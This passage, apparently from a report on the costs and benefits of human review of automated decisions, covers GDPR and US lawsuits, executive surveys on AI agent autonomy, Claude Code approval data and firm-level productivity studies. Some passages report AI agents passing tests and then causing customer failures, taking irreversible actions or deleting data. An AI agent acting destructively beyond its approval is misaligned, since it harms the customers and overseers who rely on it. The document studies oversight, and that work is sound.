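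Uber has appealed the fine. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings.

If Uber had spent €500 on investigating each of those 126 cases, it would have paid €63,000 for the year. The fine would pay for about 1.65 million such investigations. This comparison understates the cost of compliance, because the fine was also for temporary suspensions, which were probably much more common. Still, a firm can afford careful review when it makes few decisions of a kind and each one can cost someone their income.

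The regulator based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, not on the drivers' losses, so a large firm can face a large penalty even if few people were affected. The GDPR caps such fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sterling reports that Uber's would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far, and that companies often get headline fines reduced or reversed on appeal. A firm that treated Uber's fine as typical for breaking Article 22 would greatly overestimate its expected cost.

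### Pay and ride allocation

A newer case against Uber concerns decisions that people could not realistically review. In September 2026 a Dutch foundation sued over the algorithm that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The claim could run into billions of euros (Irish Examiner, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). Uber categorically rejects the allegations (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 2026).

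In an extract from the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, economists for the foundation, Stichting WIE International, estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data earned less per hour because of the automated decisions, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% lost an average of £5,337.

These averages exclude drivers who did not lose money, just over half of the Dutch group. The foundation got its data through access requests, so drivers who suspected they were losing money may be overrepresented. The figures are preliminary, and the side seeking compensation commissioned them.

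The drivers' claim is about harm that builds up over thousands of small decisions, although one poor match does little harm, as Grab said of its own trip allocation. If the court agrees that Article 22 covers these decisions and finds that no exception applies, Uber would probably have to change how it sets pay and allocates work, or get drivers' explicit consent, because it couldn't solve the problem by hiring reviewers.

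### British and European changes

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets firms fully automate most significant decisions without having to qualify for an exception. Firms must tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

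The Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping a decision still doesn't make it a human one. But a British firm whose review fails that test now usually has to provide these safeguards, while an EU firm may not be allowed to automate the decision at all.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let a firm rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. This would matter to lenders, who can nearly always hire someone to read loan applications and so find it hard to argue that automation is strictly necessary. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention. Unless EU lawmakers adopt the proposal, firms must follow the existing rules.

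### Job applicants and the Workday case

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people challenging automated decisions there often rely on older laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that the software company Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged people because of their race, age or disability. Workday wasn't the employer, but the applicant wants the court to hold it liable as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

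In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally let older applicants join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under Californian law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked her to split up the collective claim and reject wider classes that it says would "sweep in millions of applicants". She is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She has not ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated.

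Human review is central to Workday's defence. The company says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the claim. If the first argument succeeds, recruiters' decisions could protect a software supplier from a group claim even if they don't prevent discrimination. The employers could still be liable for those decisions.

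There is no reliable estimate of what Workday could owe, but an earlier settlement allows a very rough comparison. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal job-discrimination agency, accused it of using software that automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. The settlement came to at most about $1,800 per applicant. At that rate, 15,000 claims would cost about $27 million and a million claims about $1.8 billion. But iTutorGroup's software allegedly used a fixed age limit, which is much easier to prove than a biased recommendation.

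Federal agencies may bring fewer cases like Mobley's. The EEOC had supported him, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using the legal theory behind his claim, which covers practices that disadvantage a group and doesn't require proof of intent (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The order doesn't stop private lawsuits, and some states have become stricter. Connecticut, for example, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

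### A promise of human review

A lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth shows how a firm can create its own duty to have people make decisions. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital, to override doctors and stop paying for care too soon. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff but doesn't make coverage decisions.

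In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If the tool made them instead, the company may have broken that promise even where the tool's decisions were correct, though patients would still have to show that they suffered a loss.

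The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. If so, appeals have corrected roughly 0.18% of denials, and the error rate among the 99.8% that nobody challenged is unknown. The tool's true error rate is probably below 90%, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But it is likely to be far above 0.18%, because some patients with good cases were presumably too ill to try. There is no reliable public figure for the damages UnitedHealth could face.

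### Adding the law to the calculation

Firms are liable for some errors whether or not a person reviewed the decision. Air Canada owed Moffatt money because its advice was wrong, and an employer that unlawfully screens out older applicants is liable whether a person or software does the screening. Review reduces this cost only by catching errors, so the cost is already part of *L*, the loss from an uncaught error in the earlier formula.

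Where liability depends on how careful a firm was, review might also reduce the firm's liability for errors the reviewer misses. Other precautions can serve the same purpose. The SEC's action against Knight Capital, for example, concerned missing controls on its trading system, not the lack of a person approving each order. None of these cases shows how much a record of careful review is worth.

A firm can breach Article 22's restrictions, or a promise like the one UnitedHealth allegedly made, even when its decision is correct. The formula therefore needs an extra term equal to the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. Human review avoids that cost only if a court would consider the review meaningful.

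In the basic example from the start, human review loses the firm $0.28 per decision, or about $33,000 a year on 120,000 decisions. If dropping review exposed the firm to a $1 million penalty, review would be worth keeping when the chance of that penalty was above about 3.3% a year.

However, $1.50 pays for only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, which may not be enough to satisfy a court. If meaningful review cost $10 per decision and was no more accurate, the firm would lose about $1.05 million a year by using it, which is more than a certain $1 million penalty every year. But the firm couldn't keep paying penalties, because a regulator can order it to stop making decisions this way. Where an exception applies, its best option would be to automate the decisions and have people reconsider them on request.

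That option also has costs, such as explaining decisions and training staff to handle challenges. No reliable public figure exists for what complying with Article 22 costs per decision. A firm can estimate its own cost from the number of people who contest decisions and the time each case takes.

### Insurance for AI errors

Insurers have started to exclude some AI losses from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they often wouldn't have paid for a chatbot's wrong refund advice even without the exclusions. Professional liability policies are more likely to cover bad advice, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for some of those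 policies.

Firms automate decisions with very different systems, so the wording of an insurance exclusion affects which decisions are covered. An exclusion limited to generative AI could apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers but not to a simple credit-scoring equation. Some countries also don't allow insurers to cover fines.

Some insurers cover AI risks that others exclude. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools, including chatbot errors. No public claims data are detailed enough to show how often such losses occur, or whether firms with human review have fewer of them. But a firm can ask an insurer for two quotes, one with human review and one without. The difference would be the insurer's estimate of how much review reduces the insured losses, and the insurer would have a financial reason to make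 it accurate.

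## Surveys and usage data on how much firms let AI agents do alone

Companies rarely publish how many of their AI agents' actions a person checks, so most figures come from surveys of executives. Survey estimates of the share of companies that let agents act alone range from zero to about 77%, largely because the questions differ. One executive may report that agents act alone because an agent can fix a minor bug without approval, and another because an agent can sign contracts. Companies seem to have given agents more authority between mid-2025 and late 2026. It is harder to tell whether they gained from this, although the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) has linked better controls on agents with greater reported savings.

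### Executives' answers from 2024 to mid-2026

There is little data for 2024. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed 1,300 professionals that year, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a survey of people's motivations and challenges. More specific questions about what an agent may do without a person date mostly from 2025 and 2026.

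In July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in Fortune that only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. An agent doing routine tasks may still act without approval, so some of the other 94% had probably fully automated some decisions. Only 9% of the organisations had fully deployed agents, so many respondents had little experience with them.

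A month later PYMNTS, which publishes news and research on payments, surveyed 60 chief product officers at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Its report, *Agentic AI Finds a Foothold in the Automated Enterprise* (2025), found that 98% of them, or 59 of the 60, were unwilling to give agents "action-level access to core systems".

PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Lab and Into the Org* (2026) reports that by November nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some level of autonomous access. If about 60 people answered again, the change is too large to be due to chance. But "some level of autonomous access" can mean less than action-level access to core systems. If PYMNTS changed the survey question, and not only its description of the answers, the same person could have said no in August and yes in November without changing their mind.

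More than half of the technology companies were open to autonomy in November, and nearly a third would let agents carry out actions across all functions. These shares may be based on very few companies. The August percentages fit a sample with 27 goods companies and 23 services companies, which leaves ten others. If the mix was similar in November, "more than half" could mean six respondents.

In May 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 60 senior technology executives at large US wholesalers, retailers and construction firms. None fully allowed agents to act autonomously, and nearly all let them look up information but not act on it, according to *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026). Yet these companies used AI for at least 31 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked. In August 2025, more than half of goods companies had no plans to adopt agents, so the May survey is decent evidence that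 they stayed cautious. It didn't cover technology companies, so it doesn't show whether they became more cautious.

The consulting firm Protiviti asked what level of autonomy organisations envisaged for their agents, and 38% preferred semi-autonomous agents that act within defined limits. Protiviti's *From Automation to Autonomy* concludes that most organisations favour this, but 38% is not a majority, and the published summary omits the number of respondents. Among executives, 31% foresaw fully autonomous agents, compared with 16% of mid-level leaders. Protiviti suggests that mid-level leaders are closer to the operational risks. If so, surveys that question only executives will make companies look more ready for full automation than the people who would run it are.

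Survey answers about the distant future can also conflict. In a 2025 EY poll of US senior leaders, 73% believed that agents would one day manage entire business units, while 89% said that built-in human intervention would always be crucial.

### What counts as acting alone

In December 2026 EY published a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, run with the research firm Oxford Economics. 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Fewer said agents could initiate financial transactions (21%) or sign and execute contracts (19%). Respondents may disagree about which decisions are material, and an organisation counts towards the 41% even if only one agent can make or approve one kind of material decision.

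Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, which EY calls having an "agentic chain of control". Therefore, at least 85% of the organisations that let agents make or approve material decisions could not do all three.

In EY's survey, 99% of respondents reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene or repair the damage. EY did not ask how serious these problems were or how many actions the agents had taken, so the figure can't be used to estimate the error rate or the usual loss.

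The research company Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue about five kinds of AI. For each kind, more than half said it could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) gives the figures as 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for tools that write text or code, and 56% for robotic process automation. This last kind is older software that repeats fixed steps, and companies normally buy it so that nobody has to approve each step, so it should have scored much higher than a tool that drafts text. The managers may have been giving a general impression of their company's AI rather than describing each system.

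In the same survey, 45% of respondents believed their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Some companies that officially have a person review the output may therefore get little real review.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This figure measures change rather than the level of autonomy, so a company that has stopped approving password resets would count even if it approves everything else. Only about three in ten would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

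Only 49% of the respondents in Zorz's article said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This limits the alternatives to having people approve actions in advance, because a company can't check a fair sample afterwards if some actions leave no record.

| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 US product chiefs, August 2025 | Would give agents action-level access to core systems | 2% |
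| 603 business and technology leaders, July 2025 | Fully trust agents to run core processes alone | 6% |
| US product chiefs, November 2025 | Would allow some level of autonomous access | Nearly 40% |
| 60 technology executives at US goods companies, May 2026 | Fully allow agents to act autonomously | 0% |
| 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, October 2026 | Let AI take actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% |
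| 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, November 2026 | AI can act without routine review or human approval | 54–59% |
| 1,754 business and government leaders, December 2026 | Let agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |

*The last three dates are when the results appeared.*

HFS Research and the outsourcing company Genpact surveyed 545 senior executives, and nearly 80% ran agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people keeping approval authority over key decisions. This is compatible with EY's 41%, because a company could run most of its agents in these modes and still let another approve supplier payments alone. Counting processes instead of companies gives a lower figure. A report by the consultancy Capgemini put 15% of business processes as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, according to Fintech News Singapore.

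Many companies also have unclear approval rules. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 73% had identified which decisions require human oversight, but only 61% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied decision rights for AI. Three-quarters said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. The survey doesn't show how long the delays were, or how many delayed actions would have been mistakes.

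### VentureBeat's sudden fall

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat seem to show companies becoming much more cautious within a month. VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organisation lets certain changes reach its live systems on automated test results alone, without human review, or is building towards this within a year. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 75% said yes in July 2026 and 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

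The 56% is made up of 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still working towards allowing them. Over the same month, the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members each time, with 140 people in August. Plumb considers one difference between the groups, the share of respondents with the final say on buying AI, which rose from 44% to 53% in August. That rise can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than average to skip review in both months, and having more of them should have raised the figure slightly.

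The groups probably differed in other ways. Use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, and so many companies are unlikely to have adopted the same tools in a month. The share of companies that expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. If companies had really become twice as committed to human review, that share should have risen too. The August level of 32% therefore seems more useful than the trend, and it is close to the three in ten in Zorz's article.

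VentureBeat also found that 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that affected customers, at least once in the past year. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof, but such failures could still occur in only a small share of releases. If each release had a 2% chance of such a failure, a company with 47 releases a year would have a 61% chance of at least one. Some of the reported failures presumably got past a human reviewer as well.

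### Agents that companies have put to work

Executives may not know exactly what their engineers have built. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, receiving 306 valid online responses between July and October 2025. They analysed the 86 responses from people whose systems were in production or pilot use, and separately interviewed 20 teams.

Of the 86 deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before human intervention. Small chances of error at each step add up even over ten steps, so the person has something to check. The figure does not show how closely people check the work at that point, because an intervention could be a careful review or just the user's next request.

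Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately limit what an agent can do to keep it under control. The teams they interviewed often started with their own employees as users, because mistakes did less harm there and people were on hand to notice them. When agents served outside customers, an expert typically still checked the output. Many of these systems could also pause for a person without much trouble, because 66% of them could take minutes or longer to respond, which a card network cannot do.

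The study covers only agents that reached production or a pilot, with no comparable group that failed, so it can't show that short runs made these agents succeed. The researchers recruited respondents largely through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks. All questions were optional, so fewer than 86 respondents may have answered this one. Models have also improved greatly since 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

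### What users do when an agent asks permission

Anthropic can observe how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of surveying them. By default, the agent requests approval for every file it writes and every command it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can switch to full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. An executive could therefore report in a survey, in good faith, that the company's coding agent asks for permission, even though its most experienced programmers have turned the requests off.

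Experience may not fully explain the change. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting they never liked.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, which is a form of exception-based review where the user has to spot the exceptions.

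Interruptions are an imperfect measure of errors caught. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped the agent because they had all the help they needed. An interruption can also come too late if the agent has already deleted something. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its general API are irreversible.

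People nearly always approve the requests they do receive. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. Suppose this rate applies to everyone and all sessions contain the same number of actions. A user who auto-approves 20% of sessions would then block 56 of every 1,000 actions, and one who auto-approves 40% would block 42. The second user would therefore let through 14 more actions that they would have refused if asked. If those 14 are matters of taste, the user has lost almost nothing, but one of them could delete a live database.

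Like a low override rate, a 93% approval rate could reflect a good agent or an inattentive user. The software developer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate automated classifier instead checks whether each action is destructive before it runs.

Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions that customers' agents took outside Claude Code, through its programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical, but they probably also give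 the agent more chances to make mistakes.

### Sponsors and definitions

Several of these surveys come from companies that benefit when executives worry about unsupervised agents. EY, which sells risk consulting, announced another survey in September under the headline claim that autonomous AI "outpaces oversight" (EY, 2026). Protiviti advises companies on risk and governance, and IBM sells software for governing AI. The advice in Zorz's article comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells security software that restricts what systems can reach. Workato and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey, and both sell tools for building and running agents.

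Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it earns more when customers let its agents do more. It argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, a view that its usage data may well support but that also suits its business.

A survey's sponsor can get a striking result by choosing how to define a measure, without influencing anyone's answers. EY's 6% figure counts only organisations that have monitoring, detection and recovery together across most or all agents. If 40% of organisations had each control independently of the others, about 6% would have all three. Individual controls were more common in the same survey, where 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately and 52% used real-time oversight for most or all agents.

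Definitions can also make autonomy look more common than it is. EY's US business polled 202 senior AI decision-makers at public companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 91% used agents. Of those users, 85% had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement, or about 77% of everyone polled. An agent that sorts invoices overnight for a clerk to approve in the morning would seem to qualify, even though a person reviews every payment before it goes out.

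### Controls and reported savings

Among organisations with EY's full set of controls, 64% named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the others. Only about 105 organisations had the full set, but the 25-percentage-point gap is too wide to be chance. However, EconoTimes notes that this correlation doesn't show that the controls caused the savings.

Experience with AI could produce the same gap. Suppose 74% of experienced organisations and 34% of newcomers name savings as a leading benefit, whatever controls they have. If three-quarters of the organisations with full controls are experienced and only one in eight of the others are, the shares would be 64% and 39%. The difference in experience would have to be large, but organisations that can monitor nearly all their agents are unlikely to be newcomers. Organisations could also have saved money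 first and then used it to pay for the controls.

IBM's survey makes this kind of explanation more plausible. The organisations it classed as high-impact said 63% of their AI projects produced measurable business results, compared with 43% at other organisations. They were also about twice as likely to cut investment in projects that failed to deliver. Well-run companies may both report better results and follow most of the good practices a survey asks about, so it is hard to credit any one practice for the results.

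EY's question also doesn't measure how much organisations saved. An organisation that saved $10,000 and one that saved $10 million could both call savings a leading benefit. An organisation whose agents mainly brought in new customers might not mention savings.

Among surveyed organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with full controls said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. The true gap may be wider, because organisations with poor monitoring won't know about some of the errors they missed.

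Even if EY's controls caused the savings, that would not be a reason to have a person approve more decisions. The controls are for monitoring agents and recovering from their mistakes, and the organisations that had them were more willing to drop prior approval. For financial transactions, 54% would let agents act without it, compared with 33% of the other organisations. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%. If these organisations have acted on that willingness, some of the savings might come from requiring fewer approvals.

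## Why company-level returns are hard to measure

EY asked leaders whether AI agents had saved their organisations money. Economists have instead tried to measure AI's effect on whole companies by linking its use to sales, jobs and pay. Most of the newest of these studies find small effects so far. They can't show whether companies gain from human review, because the researchers recorded whether a company used AI but almost never whether a person checked the output.

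### Small average effects

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and the executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three years.

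Such a small gain is compatible with the much larger ones found in experiments. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put productivity gains in field experiments at 15–30%, but more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. US employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes that work 30% more productive, it saves roughly half an hour, or a little over 1% of a 40-hour week.

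Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used payroll records instead of executives' opinions. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect most, such as customer support and software development. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on the earnings and hours of workers who used chatbots. They could also rule out effects that large on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The payroll records end in December 2024, before most companies had deployed agents. The firms' accounts end in 2022, so the study could not measure effects on profit.

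Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, followed 13,331 listed firms from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to find statements by executives on earnings calls with investors that their firm was using or investing in AI, then compared 1,296 adopters with similar firms. Before ChatGPT's release, revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters. Afterwards it grew 1.6 points faster, although that gain was significant only at the 10% level. Employment growth was 0.7 points lower, so slower hiring seems to explain nearly half of the gain.

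The largest recent study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. AI raised labour productivity at the European firms by 4%, with no loss of jobs. The gain came from capital deepening (more equipment and software per worker), so part of it has to pay for that capital. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI adoption raised both productivity and profitability at Italian firms.

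### Adoption with and without review

These data don't distinguish firms that check all of their AI's work from firms that check none. Yotzov and colleagues asked which technologies a firm used, from text generation to robots. Humlum and Vestergaard asked whether employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to look for signs that a firm was using, piloting or investing in AI.

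A study that measures only the average effect of AI adoption can't show whether firms gain more with or without human review. Suppose AI raises profit by 3% at the half of adopters that review its output and by 1% at the half that don't. The study would find an average gain of 2%, and it would find the same average if the two figures were swapped.

The Danish survey comes closest to recording human review. It found that 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved checking quality or dealing with ethics and compliance, such as detecting homework written by AI. Chatbots therefore create some checking work while saving time elsewhere. But the 35% is a share of tasks, not hours, and the survey didn't establish whether anyone checked the output before it took effect.

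### Firms automate easy decisions first

Even if a company recorded its use of human review, its results would be hard to learn from, because managers sensibly remove review first where mistakes are unlikely. Suppose 8,000 of a firm's 10,000 monthly decisions are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 2,000 are hard, with an error rate of 8%. The overall error rate is 2%, as in the worked example near the start. Using that example's other figures, the firm gains about $16,750 a month by dropping review of the easy decisions.

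Dropping review of the hard decisions would lose about $14,000 a month, but the manager might conclude that the remaining reviewers are a waste of money too. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions would be even more misleading, since the system's error rate is 16 times as high on the reviewed ones.

Companies that use AI also differ from those that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger and more productive British firms were more likely to use it. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. That gap predated ChatGPT, so a study without earlier pay records might have attributed it to AI.

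Researchers can match adopters to similar firms, which can change the estimated effect. In an earlier version of their study, Rice and Guerrini found no effect on employment growth in a simple comparison, but after matching they found a fall of about one percentage point a year. However, researchers can match firms only on recorded facts, and a firm's accounts don't show how carefully it tested its system before dropping review.

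### Layoffs, new software and new models

Suppose the firm that replaced 50 claims clerks in the earlier example also dismisses its five checkers. At $60,000 each, it saves $3.3 million a year in salaries. If the errors the checkers would have caught cost $500,000, the firm is still $2.8 million better off before paying for the system. But dropping review lost it $200,000, because the checkers' salaries were only $300,000 of the savings. Rice and Guerrini warn of a similar problem in their data, where restructuring plans may coincide with announcements about AI.

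Comparing a firm before and after it drops review can also be misleading, because the AI may improve in the meantime. Suppose a system makes 200 errors a month and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 80 get through. The firm then installs a better model, which makes 100 errors a month, and drops review at the same time. Dropping review added 60 errors a month, because reviewers would have caught 60 of the new model's 100. But the before-and-after comparison shows an increase of only 20, from 80 to 100.

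AI models are changing fast enough to make measuring company-level returns a serious problem. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. The share of British firms using AI also rose, from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the following winter, so a comparison group of non-users can shrink while researchers are studying it.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm's figures can look worst while it is doing useful preparation. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that major new technologies require investments that official statistics measure poorly, such as training people and redesigning their jobs. At first, staff spend time on these investments but nobody counts the results as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the investments pay off, and measured growth is too high because nobody counted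 them as an input. On a graph, the dip and later rise form a J.

For example, say 20 people process 10,000 claims a month, and four of them spend a year preparing test cases and rules for an AI system. The other 16 process 8,000 claims a month, so output per employee across all 20 falls by 20%. When all 20 return to claims and use the system, they process 13,000 a month. A study that began during the preparation would find a gain of 62.5%, while one that began before it would find 30%.

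Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that measured US productivity would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 if it had included the hidden investments related to computer hardware and software.

Some early losses are real, however. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied US factories using survey data for 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. For plants whose adoption depended on having enough AI expertise, the estimated loss was about 44%, which the researchers don't consider typical. Stocks of unfinished goods grew, and at older plants about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked. Early adopters later grew faster on average.

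Evidence from these factories has limited relevance to current AI. Only 22.8% of US plants used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and chatbots like ChatGPT had not been released. Rice and Guerrini's newer figures also move from a loss to a gain, but partly because the mix of firms changed. Firms that adopted AI before late 2018 are included only in the loss, and those that adopted it after ChatGPT's release are included only in the gain. The later adopters may simply have bought better AI.

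The J-curve can make a short study overstate the benefits of full automation. A firm that drops review saves wages immediately. A firm that keeps its reviewers and uses the errors they find to improve the system spends more in the first year and benefits later. But managers can use the J-curve to excuse a bad project, since a promising system and a useless one may both lose money at first.

### Missing failures and misplaced gains

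Executives have more reason to tell investors about a successful AI system than about one they switched off. Rice and Guerrini count a firm as an adopter once it has reported AI use in two consecutive quarters, and they never remove it from that group. A firm that mentions a pilot once and then abandons it is therefore not counted as an adopter. If an adopter later returns to human decisions, its results from then on still count as results of AI.

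The firms that do worst may close and drop out of the data. McElheran and colleagues found faster growth among early adopters that survived. If 20 of 100 equally large adopters closed and the other 80 increased their output by 5%, data on the survivors would show 5% growth, but the total output of the original 100 would have fallen by 16%.

Gains can also appear in work that the AI didn't do. At Alibaba, workers handled their own chats slightly better while an AI agent took some of the routine ones. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it. That estimate is large enough to treat cautiously, but even small spillovers can reverse a comparison between plants with and without AI. If AI raised productivity by 1% at the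 plants using it and by 3% at their sister plants, the AI plants would appear to have fallen behind.

Losses can move between departments too. If an unreviewed system wrongly refuses refunds, the refunds team saves money while the complaints team gets busier.

### Ruling out a rare disaster

In the worked example with a tail loss, a firm that drops review has roughly a 55% chance of avoiding a large error for three months. A survey at that point would find that most such firms had saved money, even though dropping review loses money on average.

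Survey averages can also hide very large falls in productivity. To calculate their average, Yotzov and colleagues counted every fall of more than 5% as 7.5%. A firm whose sales per employee had halved would therefore count the same as one whose sales per employee had fallen by 6%.

The same example gave a figure of about 150,000 clean decisions, or 15 months' output, to rule out an error that occurs once in 50,000. The figure comes from the chance of seeing no such error in *N* decisions, which is about

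**e^(−N/50,000)**

This falls to 5% when *N* is about three times 50,000, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. The firm can then rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A fairly safe system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one disaster in 100,000 decisions, half the rate the firm wants to rule out, it has a 22% chance of making 150,000 decisions without a disaster. After one disaster, the firm would need about 237,000 decisions in total, or nearly two years' worth, to rule out the higher rate. The firm would probably want to replace the model before then, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

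The rule also assumes that errors occur independently. But one fault can affect thousands of decisions at once, as with Zalando's prices, so 150,000 error-free decisions under one version of the software are weak evidence about the risk from the next update.

### A study that could answer the question

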